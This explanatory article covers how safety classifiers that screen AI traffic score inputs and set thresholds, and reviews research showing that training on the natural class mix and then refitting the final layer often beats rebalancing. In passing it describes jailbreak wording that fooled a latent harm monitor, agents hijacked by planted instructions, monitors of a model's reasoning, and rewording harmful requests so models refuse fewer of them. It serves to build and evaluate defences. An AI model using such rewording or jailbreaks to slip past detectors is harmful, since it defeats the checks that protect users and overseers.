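# Decoupling feature learning from decision thresholds in safety classifiers

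## What a classifier learns and what it decides

A safety classifier is a program that sorts an AI system's traffic into dangerous and benign. It may read what a user types, what a language model writes back, or the numbers the model computes while writing. Companies that run chatbots use such classifiers to stop, for instance, requests for help with biological weapons. Dangerous cases are rare, often far below one percent of traffic, so the available training data is imbalanced too. Many developers rebalance training, either by showing the classifier dangerous examples much more often than they occur or by giving mistakes on them more weight. Research on imbalanced data, most of it in image recognition, suggests that rebalancing can damage what a network learns, and that it is often better to train on the natural mix and correct the decisions afterwards.

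### From input to verdict

A modern classifier is usually a neural network. Most of the network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called the features or the representation. They capture properties of the input that were useful in training. Some of these properties are easy to name, such as the topic, the tone or the presence of a chemical name, but many are not. The last part of the network, called the final layer or head, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias to produce a score, or logit. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) writes the two parts as separate functions, which makes it possible to train them on different data.

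A classifier with many classes computes a score for each and picks the highest. With two classes, dangerous and benign, one score is enough. It estimates the log-odds of harm, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of about −9.2 means a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm.

Some safety classifiers use features that another model has learned. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations while the model writes its answer. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and converts the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The language model computes those activations anyway, so running the probe takes almost no extra computation.

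To turn a score into a decision, the developer needs a threshold. The system flags every input whose score reaches the threshold and lets the rest through. Flagging may mean blocking the answer or only sending it on for closer review.

Training determines the score a classifier gives each input, and therefore how inputs rank from least to most suspicious. Inputs that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. Changing the threshold takes a second and requires no retraining, but it can't change the ranking. If a student's harmless question about vaccines scores higher than a real attempt to grow a pathogen, any threshold that catches the attempt also flags the question.

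The usual measure of the ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score does not change it.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give an example of a ranking that no threshold can fix. They tested Latent Guard, a published method that detects harm from a language model's activations, on harmful and harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreak wording, which is meant to get around a model's safety training. They added the share of harmful requests the method passed to the share of harmless ones it flagged, a sum that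 would be 1.0 for a coin flip. Latent Guard scored between 0.78 and 0.96 on all fifteen models, while Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, scored 0.50. Moving Latent Guard's threshold would mostly have traded one error for the other, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlapped.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate of the dangerous class, meaning its share of all inputs, is then one in 10,000. This rate is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%, and the share with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05%.

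Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Each is calculated from one class only, so neither depends on how common dangerous cases are. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does depend on this. Here are two possible thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
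|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Dangerous messages flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 20 | 5 |
| Benign messages flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| All flags | about 1,080 | about 10,100 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 0.9% |

Although the false-positive rate is only 0.1%, more than nine flags in ten are wrong. Lowering the threshold catches 15 more dangerous messages but flags about 9,000 more benign ones, or about 600 for each extra catch. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens when a message is flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from telephone fraud, where a bank may accept many needless callbacks before large transfers but is unlikely to accept the same error rate when blocking routine calls.

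The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, use to restate precision for any base rate, is

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

This relationship is easier to remember in terms of odds. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a message is dangerous, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. At the higher threshold, that ratio is 80% over 0.1%, or 800. But the odds that a message is dangerous are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is correct are only about 8 to 100. For half of all flags to be correct at 80% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 80 of the 999,900 benign messages, a false-positive rate of 0.008%.

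A lower base rate can therefore sharply reduce precision even though the classifier and its AUROC stay the same. In a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% when one in a thousand is.

Published tests often hide this because attacks make up a large share of their test sets. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors for hijacked agents, which are language models that use tools such as e-mail and payments and have followed instructions an attacker planted in what they read. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, the test sets that mixed both classes contained between 16% and 86% attacks or anomalies. On a test set that is half dangerous, the classifier in the table would show a precision of 99.9%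 at its higher threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, still a high rate next to one in 10,000, one of their detectors with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) had warned of the same problem in bioinformatics in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Readers of a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate tend to mistake a small false-positive rate for a small number of false alarms. The AUROC remains a fair measure of ranking, but it is a poor guide to the number of false alarms.

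A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the messages to which it gives a 10% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking. A classifier that gave every message in the example a probability of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Doubling every score of a well-calibrated classifier would make its probabilities wrong without changing the ranking. Calibration matters when a developer chooses a threshold by reasoning about risk. A rule such as stepping in whenever the risk exceeds one in 200 works only if about one in 200 of the messages given that probability are harmful.

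### Why developers rebalance

A program that never flags anything classifies 999,900 of the million messages correctly, so it is 99.99% accurate. The classifier in the table, at its higher threshold, makes about 1,020 errors and is 99.90% accurate, which is lower even though the classifier is useful and the program detects nothing.

Training a neural network reduces a loss rather than maximising accuracy directly. The loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples, so the benign examples dominate it too. Networks also learn from small batches of data, and Kang and colleagues used batches of 512 images. With natural sampling, where every training example has the same chance of selection, only about one in twenty batches of 512 messages from the example would contain a dangerous one. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, a survey by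 Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), reports that networks trained on such uneven data are usually biased towards the common classes and do badly on the rare ones.

Developers have two standard ways to correct for class imbalance, resampling and reweighting. Resampling changes how often each example appears in training, by repeating rare examples or dropping common ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a network may overfit to the few rare examples when they are repeated, and that dropping common examples discards information about the common class. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each class by a weight. A common weight is the inverse of the class's frequency, so in the example an error on a dangerous message would count 10,000 times as much as one on a benign message.

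Resampling can be done to different degrees. Kang and colleagues make the chance of drawing from a class proportional to its number of examples raised to a power *q* between 0 and 1. When *q* is 1, sampling is natural, and one message in 10,000 is dangerous. When *q* is ½, about one draw in 100 is dangerous. When *q* is 0, sampling is class-balanced, so half of all draws are dangerous and the same 100 dangerous messages are drawn repeatedly.

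Rebalancing gives the rare examples more influence on the features, which may improve or spoil them, but it also lowers the effective decision threshold. A network trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless messages learns the odds in that mix, so messages that it gives a 50% chance of harm would be harmful only about once in 10,000 times in the service's real traffic. At the usual threshold of 50%, the network now flags far more messages and recall goes up. The developer may conclude that the network has become better at recognising harm, when lowering the original network's threshold might have worked just as well.

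This complaint predates deep learning. In 2000, Provost pointed out in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101* that the 50% threshold is only a default. It suits a user who wants the highest accuracy on data with the same mix of classes as the training data, which people looking for rare and costly events almost never want. He had seen many studies demonstrate a problem with imbalanced data and then "solve" it by resampling, mostly without checking whether setting the threshold correctly would have been enough. As far as he knew, it was an open question whether rebalancing could systematically improve prediction.

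Almost two decades later, Kang and colleagues studied the question in deep networks, asking whether rebalancing, when it helps, does so by improving the features or by shifting the decision boundaries. Their results favoured natural sampling for learning features, at least on photographs.

The claim to be tested is that the two jobs are better done separately. The developer first learns features from the natural mix of data, then adjusts the decision by refitting the final layer, correcting the scores for the base rate or moving the threshold. A threshold is easier to change than a network. The dispute is over whether the natural mix yields features that are as good for the rare class, which may have only a hundred examples. Provost himself granted that with extreme imbalance and limited data, part of the problem is that there are too few rare cases to learn from. Changing the threshold or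 repeating the same hundred messages during training can't fix that shortage.

### Detectors, monitors and refusals

A harm detector scores a request, an answer or a whole exchange for dangerous content. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs to guard Anthropic's Claude models against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold is explicit, and for several classifiers they set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

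A monitor, in the narrower sense, watches what an AI system itself does. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) inspects the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, and intervenes in severe cases. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also uses the word "monitor" for a system that looks for dangerous biology and hacking content, which makes it a harm detector. On a deliberately hard test set, that system's recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Calculating precision from recall also requires the false-positive rate and the base rate, whether the system is called a monitor or a harm detector.

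A refusal is different because the language model itself declines to help. Developers train the model to refuse, and it generates a refusal word by word, like any other answer. The model must internally distinguish the requests it refuses from those it answers, but it has no separate harm score for an operator to read and no visible threshold to move. Mishra and colleagues treat a model's refusals as a detector with a single operating point, meaning one fixed pair of recall and false-positive rate, whereas a monitor has a pair for every threshold. They reworded harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look alarming. The median of their fifteen models refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare a monitor fairly with a model, they had to set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

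Changing how readily a model refuses therefore usually requires more training. When OpenAI wanted GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with high-risk accounts, it trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into the model, which OpenAI can switch on where needed. The ordinary boundary again gives a single pair of rates, with the model handling 99.8% of severe biology requests safely and avoiding needless refusal on 97.8% of benign ones.

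*Refusal Tokens* (2024) makes the threshold a setting that the user can adjust. It trains a model to begin each reply with a special marker that stands for either refusing or responding. The model refuses if the probability it assigns to the refusal marker exceeds a number the user chooses. Changing this number changed both the share of requests the model rightly refused and the share it wrongly refused, without retraining.

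## Which data mix gives the best features

A finished classifier's accuracy does not show whether rebalancing the data improved its features or only shifted its decisions. In 2019, two research groups published the same method for finding out. They trained the features on one mix of data and the final layer on another, then checked whether the features or the final layer accounted for the gain.

### The freeze-and-refit test

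The researchers start with joint training, the usual method, in which they train the features and the final layer together under one sampling rule. They then freeze the features (every weight below the final layer), replace the final layer with a randomly initialized one, and train it, often under a different sampling rule. Repeating this for every pair of rules produces a grid of classifiers. Any difference in accuracy between two classifiers with the same frozen features comes from the final layer, and any difference between two whose final layers were trained under the same rule comes from the features.

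Kang and colleagues applied the test to photographs. Their main dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 object classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each. Places-LT has 365 scene classes with 5 to 4,980 images each. LT means "long-tailed", which describes data with a few large classes and many small ones. Both datasets are cut-down versions of balanced collections. The third, iNaturalist 2018, covers 8,142 species and is naturally uneven. All three test sets are balanced, so a class with 5 training images counts as much as one with 1,280. Kang and colleagues also report accuracy separately for common classes (more than 100 training images), medium ones (20 to 100) and rare ones (fewer than 20).

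Their sampling rules differ in the exponent *q* described earlier. Written out for *C* classes, where class *j* has *n*ⱼ training examples, the chance that the next example comes from class *j* is

*p*ⱼ = *n*ⱼ^*q* / (*n*₁^*q* + *n*₂^*q* + … + *n*_C^*q*)

With natural sampling (*q* = 1), the network sees the largest class of ImageNet-LT 256 times as often as the smallest. With square-root sampling (*q* = ½) it sees it 16 times as often, and with class-balanced sampling (*q* = 0) equally often. Kang and colleagues added a fourth rule, progressively balanced sampling, which moves from natural to class-balanced as training goes on. After *t* of *T* passes through the data, the chance of drawing from class *j* is

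*p*ⱼ(*t*) = (1 − *t*/*T*) × (natural chance) + (*t*/*T*) × (class-balanced chance)

### Four ways to rebalance a final layer

Kang and colleagues also compared four ways of rebalancing the decision after freezing the features. The most direct is to retrain the final layer with class-balanced sampling, which took 10 passes through the data, compared with 90 for training the whole network.

Another method, nearest class mean, needs no further training. It averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closest.

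Weight normalisation needs no further training either. The final layer holds one list of weights per class, and Kang and colleagues noticed that after joint training with natural sampling these lists were longer, in the geometric sense, for common classes than for rare ones, a pattern that depends on the optimiser. Longer weights produce larger scores, so common classes win more of the close calls. The correction divides each class's weights by a power of their length:

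new *w*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ / ‖*w*ⱼ‖^*τ*

Setting *τ* to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 1 makes the weights of all classes equal in length. The best value on ImageNet-LT was 0.7. The fourth method, learned scaling, also keeps the direction of each class's weights, but it learns one multiplier per class from class-balanced data instead of calculating it from the weights' length.

The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in percent, for ResNeXt-50, a standard image network.

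| | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, natural sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Joint training, class-balanced | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Joint training, square-root | 64.3 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Joint training, progressively balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural features, retrained final layer | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |
| Natural features, nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
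| Natural features, normalised weights | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |
| Natural features, learned scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |

Under joint training, every rebalanced sampling rule beats natural sampling overall, and class-balanced sampling doubles the accuracy on rare classes. These results alone would suggest that rebalancing is the right way to train.

The network trained with natural sampling scored only 7.7% on rare classes, but its features contained much more information about those classes than its original final layer used. With the final layer retrained on the same features, the network reached 27.0% on rare classes and 49.5% overall, more than any jointly trained network in the table.

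The same table allows a rough comparison of features between the jointly trained class-balanced network and the natural network with a retrained final layer. Both final layers learned from class-balanced data, but the network with natural features scores 4.4 points higher overall and 11.5 points higher on rare classes. The comparison is imperfect because in joint training the final layer has to learn while the features are still changing. In the full grid, Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by refitting final layers on the features from all four sampling rules. Natural sampling gave the best results overall and on medium and rare classes, but not on common classes.

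Freezing the features while retraining the final layer on rebalanced data gave 49.5% accuracy. Continuing to train the whole network along with the final layer gave only 46.3%. Cutting the size of the training steps to a tenth raised this to 48.8%, and retraining only the last block of layers together with the final layer gave 48.9%. All three alternatives were also worse than frozen features on rare classes, which the extra training was meant to help, scoring between 22.8% and 24.5%. So rebalanced training can harm features even after the network has learned them from the natural mix.

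Retraining the final layer lowered accuracy on common classes from 65.9% to 61.5%, and normalising the weights lowered it further, to 59.1%. The parameter *τ* works somewhat like a threshold, since accuracy steadily falls on common classes and rises on rare ones as *τ* increases.

When Kang and colleagues replaced the linear final layer with a small network, accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 49.4% to 48.0% with two layers and 47.7% with three. On iNaturalist it fell from 68.2% to 61.2% with two layers and 62.8% with three. They took this as a sign that the features probably already separate the classes well. The larger final layer may also have overfit the few rare examples, which class-balanced sampling repeats many times.

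The results on the other two datasets are similar but provide less evidence about features. On Places-LT, retraining the final layer raised overall accuracy from 30.2% to 36.7% and rare-class accuracy from 8.2% to 24.9%, while normalising the weights raised them to 37.9% and 31.8%. That network had already trained on the full, balanced ImageNet collection, so its features did not come from uneven data alone. On iNaturalist, after 200 passes with ResNet-50, normalising the weights raised overall accuracy from 65.8% to 69.3% and brought common, medium and rare species to within about two points of one another, while nearest class mean lowered overall accuracy to 63.1%. On both datasets, a naturally trained network gains from a better final layer, but the comparison between sampling rules for the features rests on ImageNet-LT.

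### The nine-way comparison

The other group reached the same conclusion on different data and extended it from resampling to reweighting. In *BBN*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of training: plain training on the natural mix, class-balanced resampling, and reweighting each example by the inverse of its class's size. They tested all nine combinations of one method for the features and one for the final layer. Their data was a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest.

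Features from plain training gave fewer errors than features from either kind of rebalancing, however the final layer was fitted. Rebalancing the final layer, though, reduced errors with all three sets of features. The best of the nine combinations used features from plain training and a final layer fitted on resampled data. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated feature quality on this dataset, the error rate was 58.6% with features from plain training, 63.2% with reweighted features and 63.7% with resampled ones. Rebalancing the features raised the error rate by about five points, similar to the gap on ImageNet-LT.

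Zhou and colleagues tested whether rebalanced features are worse in general or only tuned to a different mix of classes. They took the features learned on CIFAR-100 and fitted new final layers for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the natural features were again better. The outcome was the same when they took features learned on the 2017 edition of iNaturalist and fitted final layers for both the 2017 and 2018 editions, so it is hard to attribute the result to one small dataset.

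They also measured the features directly, computing the average feature vector for each class in a long-tailed CIFAR-10 and the average distance of the class's images from it. Rebalanced training left images more spread out within their classes, especially the common ones, which makes classes more likely to overlap. In a harm detector the common class is benign traffic, so the same kind of damage could appear as false alarms, but that can't be inferred from an experiment on object photographs.

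BBN is a network with two branches, one fed natural data and the other fed data that favours rare classes. During training, the emphasis shifts gradually from the first branch to the second. This gave an error rate of 17.8% on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Giving both branches equal emphasis throughout raised the error to 21.6%, and reversing the order raised it to 22.7%. *LDAM*, a method from the same year, depends on a similar order. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) reports that its developers found reweighting and resampling both did worse than plain training until they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They therefore trained on the natural mix first and rebalanced only after lowering the learning rate.

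### A repeat on text

Harm detectors mostly read text, and they usually start from a pretrained language model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil is the Classifier*, ran the nine-way comparison under these conditions. They fine-tuned BERT to name the relation that a sentence expresses between two marked people, places or things. They made their dataset, FewRel-LT, by choosing 50 relations at random and removing training sentences until the largest relation had 500 and the smallest about five. The test set had 100 sentences for each relation.

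Rebalancing again improved the results of joint training. The macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, rose from 70.1 with natural sampling to 71.6 with class-balanced sampling and 71.7 with reweighting. In the grid, the improvement again came from the final layer. Natural features scored higher than resampled or reweighted ones however Yu and colleagues fitted the final layer, and for any given features, a rebalanced final layer scored higher than a natural one.

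This is the closest of the three studies to a safety classifier. Rebalanced fine-tuning left BERT's features less useful than natural fine-tuning did, even though BERT already had useful features from pretraining. But the joint-training gains are small, at about one and a half points, and the dataset has only 5,499 training sentences. Yu and colleagues also trained jointly on TACRED, a larger relation dataset with its original uneven mix, where rebalancing gained less than a point. The freeze-and-refit comparison covers only FewRel-LT.

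### Why rebalancing might damage features

Zhou and colleagues blamed the damage from resampling on two familiar risks, that the model memorises repeated examples and that training data is discarded. They argued that reweighting distorts the data distribution because it changes, and can even reverse, how much each class counts in training.

Both risks of resampling can arise at once. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, trained networks on a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with 10,847 images, 500 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. Class-balanced sampling draws about 108 images from each of the 100 classes per pass, so over the 200 passes of training the network sees each image in the smallest class some 4,300 times and each image in the largest class about 43 times. Natural sampling would have shown it every image 200 times. Random cropping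 and mirroring vary the repeats slightly, but they don't add new objects or settings. Vigneswaran, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification*, also attribute poor features to the limited visual diversity of oversampled classes.

Class-balanced sampling lowered accuracy for every group of classes in this experiment, including the rare ones. Overall accuracy fell from 39.7% to 34.0%, and rare-class accuracy from 10.8% to 9.2%. The training loss ended near zero, as it did under the other sampling rules, which fits Yuan's explanation that the network had memorised the repeats. With a milder imbalance, where the smallest class had 9 images, rare-class accuracy hardly changed (14.1% against 13.9%), though common classes still lost 7.6 points. Progressively balanced sampling gave higher rare-class accuracy than natural sampling in all three runs at both levels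 of imbalance.

Yuan's result also limits what one can conclude about joint training, because class-balanced sampling improved the jointly trained network on ImageNet-LT but made the one on CIFAR-100 worse. Very small classes can't fully explain the difference, since the smallest classes in both datasets have five images. Yuan trained the features and the final layer together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them got worse. Yuan also calculates that class-balanced sampling multiplies the variance of a five-image class's contribution to the training steps by about 470. That is the square of the 22-fold increase in the class's weight, so the useful signal and the noise grow by the same factor, and the calculation does little to explain the worse result on CIFAR-100.

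The results for reweighting complicate the explanation based on repeated examples. Reweighting neither repeats nor drops examples, yet in Zhou and colleagues' evaluation its features were almost as poor as those from resampling. But multiplying an example's loss by 22 pushes the network, on average, in the same direction as showing it the example 22 times, so a network can also overfit to a few heavily weighted examples. The evidence does not show whether memorisation or a distorted distribution causes the poor features, and these may be two descriptions of the same process.

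In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific explanation, that repeating rare examples teaches a network irrelevant details they happen to share. They took images of handwritten digits, made some digits rare, and coloured the images. Common digits appeared in any of ten colours, but each rare digit appeared in only one. A network that sees those few rare images repeatedly can learn the colour instead of the shape. On the coloured digits, class-balanced sampling did worse than natural sampling for both common and rare digits. It also did worse than learning features with natural sampling and then retraining the final layer. On the plain digits, class-balanced sampling learned better features than natural sampling, so rebalancing does not always damage features.

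The comparison is imperfect because Shi and colleagues also gave the coloured digits wrong labels with a probability of one in four, and a network can memorise repeated wrong labels too. Heat maps, which show the parts of a photograph that influenced the network, still support their explanation. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with class-balanced sampling sometimes relied on an animal's posture rather than its appearance, or on a person standing near a vehicle.

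Dangerous training messages could easily share details of this kind. If most of the hundred examples came from one team of testers, they might have the same length, politeness or formatting, and a detector that saw them thousands of times could learn the testers' style. Natural sampling leaves such a shortcut in the data but gives the network fewer chances to memorise it.

### Natural sampling is not the best possible

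On ImageNet-LT, CIFAR-100 and FewRel-LT, rebalancing usually improved jointly trained models but left worse features than natural sampling. Other ways of training may beat all the methods compared. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) argues that conventional training on long-tailed data gives poor features for common and rare classes alike, and proposes a different way of learning them before the final layer is rebalanced. *Long-Tailed Classification with Gradual Balanced Loss and Adaptive Feature Generation* (2022) points out that researchers had studied sampling rules thoroughly but had paid much less attention to how different reweighted losses affect the features. Zhou and colleagues tested only the crudest of these losses, with weights equal to the inverse of class size. The result may also not extend to semi-supervised learning, where a model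 labels part of its own training data. *Rethinking Re-Sampling in Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that natural sampling biases those labels towards common classes, and the network then learns from them.

Freezing the features and refitting the classifier is now used both as a training method and as a control. *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (2026) learns features of blood cells from the natural mix, then rebalances the classifier. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers run it as a control before crediting a more elaborate method with a gain on rare classes.

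Terven and colleagues trained networks with a logit-adjusted loss, which builds the base-rate correction into training, and then refitted only the final layer on class-balanced batches. Rare-class accuracy rose by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT, although overall accuracy fell on ImageNet-LT. The final layer was therefore still limiting rare-class accuracy, even after training with the corrected loss. These gains were measured against the same network before refitting, so they don't show whether the corrected loss gives better features than plain training.

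### From many classes to two

The case for natural sampling may be weaker for a harm detector than for these image and text classifiers, mainly because of how the common data is labelled. A network that has to tell a thousand kinds of object apart must learn features such as fur, wheels and leaves from the common classes, and it can reuse them for the rare ones. In a two-class detector, all the common data is labelled "benign", so the labels don't train the network to distinguish a cake recipe from a question about enzymes. The network can bring its average loss close to zero by giving every message a very low probability of harm, so the natural mix may teach it little that helps with dangerous messages. Pretraining reduces this worry, because a language model already distinguishes cakes from enzymes, but the evidence from BERT comes from a task with 50 classes rather than two.

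The imbalance is also far greater in the example of a million messages a day, where benign messages outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1. In FewRel-LT, the largest relation is about a hundred times the size of the smallest and accounts for 9% of the training sentences.

The scoring also differs. A balanced test weights every class equally, so with two classes, one point of recall counts as much as one point of false-positive rate. For the service in the example, one point of recall is one dangerous message a day, while one point of false-positive rate is about 10,000 benign ones. Features that do best on a balanced test might therefore do worse than others at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where only the highest-scoring benign messages matter. The 4.4-point loss on common classes seems acceptable on ImageNet-LT, but the same drop in a detector's accuracy on benign messages would mean about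 44,000 more false alarms a day.

Balanced accuracy also depends on both the ranking of examples and the choice of decision boundary, though refitting every final layer the same way removes much of this problem. AUROC would measure only the ranking. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) used a multi-class version of AUROC to score jointly trained networks on ImageNet. Repeating rare examples lowered the score slightly under extreme imbalance, which agrees with the later findings. But the paper cautions that this is not strong evidence, because repeated runs of the same method could differ by more than four points.

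Researchers still train two-class text detectors with rebalancing from the start. *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) resampled a hate-speech dataset to an even split before training, although hateful sentences were the majority in that dataset, at 82%. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to detect anti-immigrant comments, with extra weight on the rarer class. The many-class results are a reason for developers of such detectors to try natural features with a refitted final layer, but they don't show that these will be better for two classes. To find out, developers would have to run the freeze-and-refit grid on their own two-class data and compare recall at the false-positive rate they can accept.

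## When reweighting or resampling still helps

Natural sampling has given better features in most experiments so far, but several recent papers report gains from rebalancing during training. Whether rebalancing helps depends largely on how long the network trains and how many rare classes it has to tell apart.

### Class weights wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether class weights change what a deep network ends up predicting. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by a factor as small as 1/256. Throughout training, they recorded the share of test images the network labelled as dogs.

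Early in training the weights had a large effect on this share, but after 1,000 passes through the data the share had no clear relation to them. Predictions for individual images were also similar. For the average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each model's label was a majority vote over nine runs. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 passes to settle.

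This happens because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. An example on the right side of the boundary by a margin *m* adds roughly e^(−*m*) to the loss. Multiplying that by a weight *w* has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln *w*, which is about 5.5 for a weight of 256. A shift of 5.5 matters a lot when margins are around 2, but very little once they have grown into the hundreds. In the limit, the boundary depends only on where the nearest training examples lie. Mathematicians had already proved this for linear networks, and Byrd and Lipton's results suggest that something similar holds for ordinary deep networks.

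The effect of repeating rare examples should fade in the same way, since a copy lies at the same point as the original. Dropping common examples is different because it removes some of the points that determine the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of either the cat or the dog pictures and weighted the loss to compensate, the network still favoured the class with more pictures.

Class weights keep some influence under L2 regularisation, because this penalty on large parameters stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, sets no such limit, and the weights still lost their influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, also preserved some of the weights' effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

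The effect of a class weight of 100 therefore depends on the number of training passes, the size of the penalty and the design of the network, which makes the weight a poor substitute for a threshold. Weights still matter in practice, because a text classifier fine-tuned for three passes is in the phase where they have the most effect. The result is also compatible with the finding that reweighting left worse features, because Byrd and Lipton measured predictions rather than the quality of features, and because researchers usually train image networks with batch normalisation and a penalty on large parameters.

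### What reweighting changes early in training

Early in training, weighting the loss can help a network learn rare classes sooner. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When they weighted the loss by the inverse of class size, the network had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

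They explain this order with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It replaces everything below the final layer with a list of numbers for each training example, its features, which training can adjust freely. They justify this on the grounds that a large network can produce almost any features for its training examples. The scores are the product *WH*, where *H* contains the features and *W* contains the weights of the final layer.

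The model also replaces the usual loss with the squared distance between the scores and a target table, *Z*, which has a row for each class and a column for each example. Each column has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others, shifted so that the column averages zero.

Singular value decomposition splits *Z* into independent patterns. Each pattern is a distinction between classes, and its strength, *σ*, depends on how many examples it involves. Suppose half the classes are common, half are rare, and each common class has *R* times as many examples as each rare one. If we scale the strengths so that distinctions among rare classes have strength 1, distinctions among common classes have strength √*R*, and the distinction between common and rare classes has strength √((*R* + 1)/2).

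If training starts from very small values, the model learns each distinction separately, in a sudden step, at a time proportional to 1/*σ*. Strong distinctions therefore come first. Reweighting multiplies the speed of each pattern by a factor *λ*, so the time becomes 1/(*σλ*). Zhao and Thrampoulidis used weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, which almost equalises the speeds. With *R* = 100, the formulas give these learning times, each relative to the first distinction learned:

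| Distinction | Strength | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common from common | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Common from rare | 7.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Rare from rare | 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

With the ordinary loss, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions, as a fraction of the time taken to learn the first, is √*R* − 1, which grows without limit as the imbalance gets worse. With the reweighted loss, it never exceeds √2 − 1 (about 0.41). Both models reach the same scores if trained long enough. Reweighting helps when training stops after the reweighted model has learned to separate the rare classes but before the ordinary one has.

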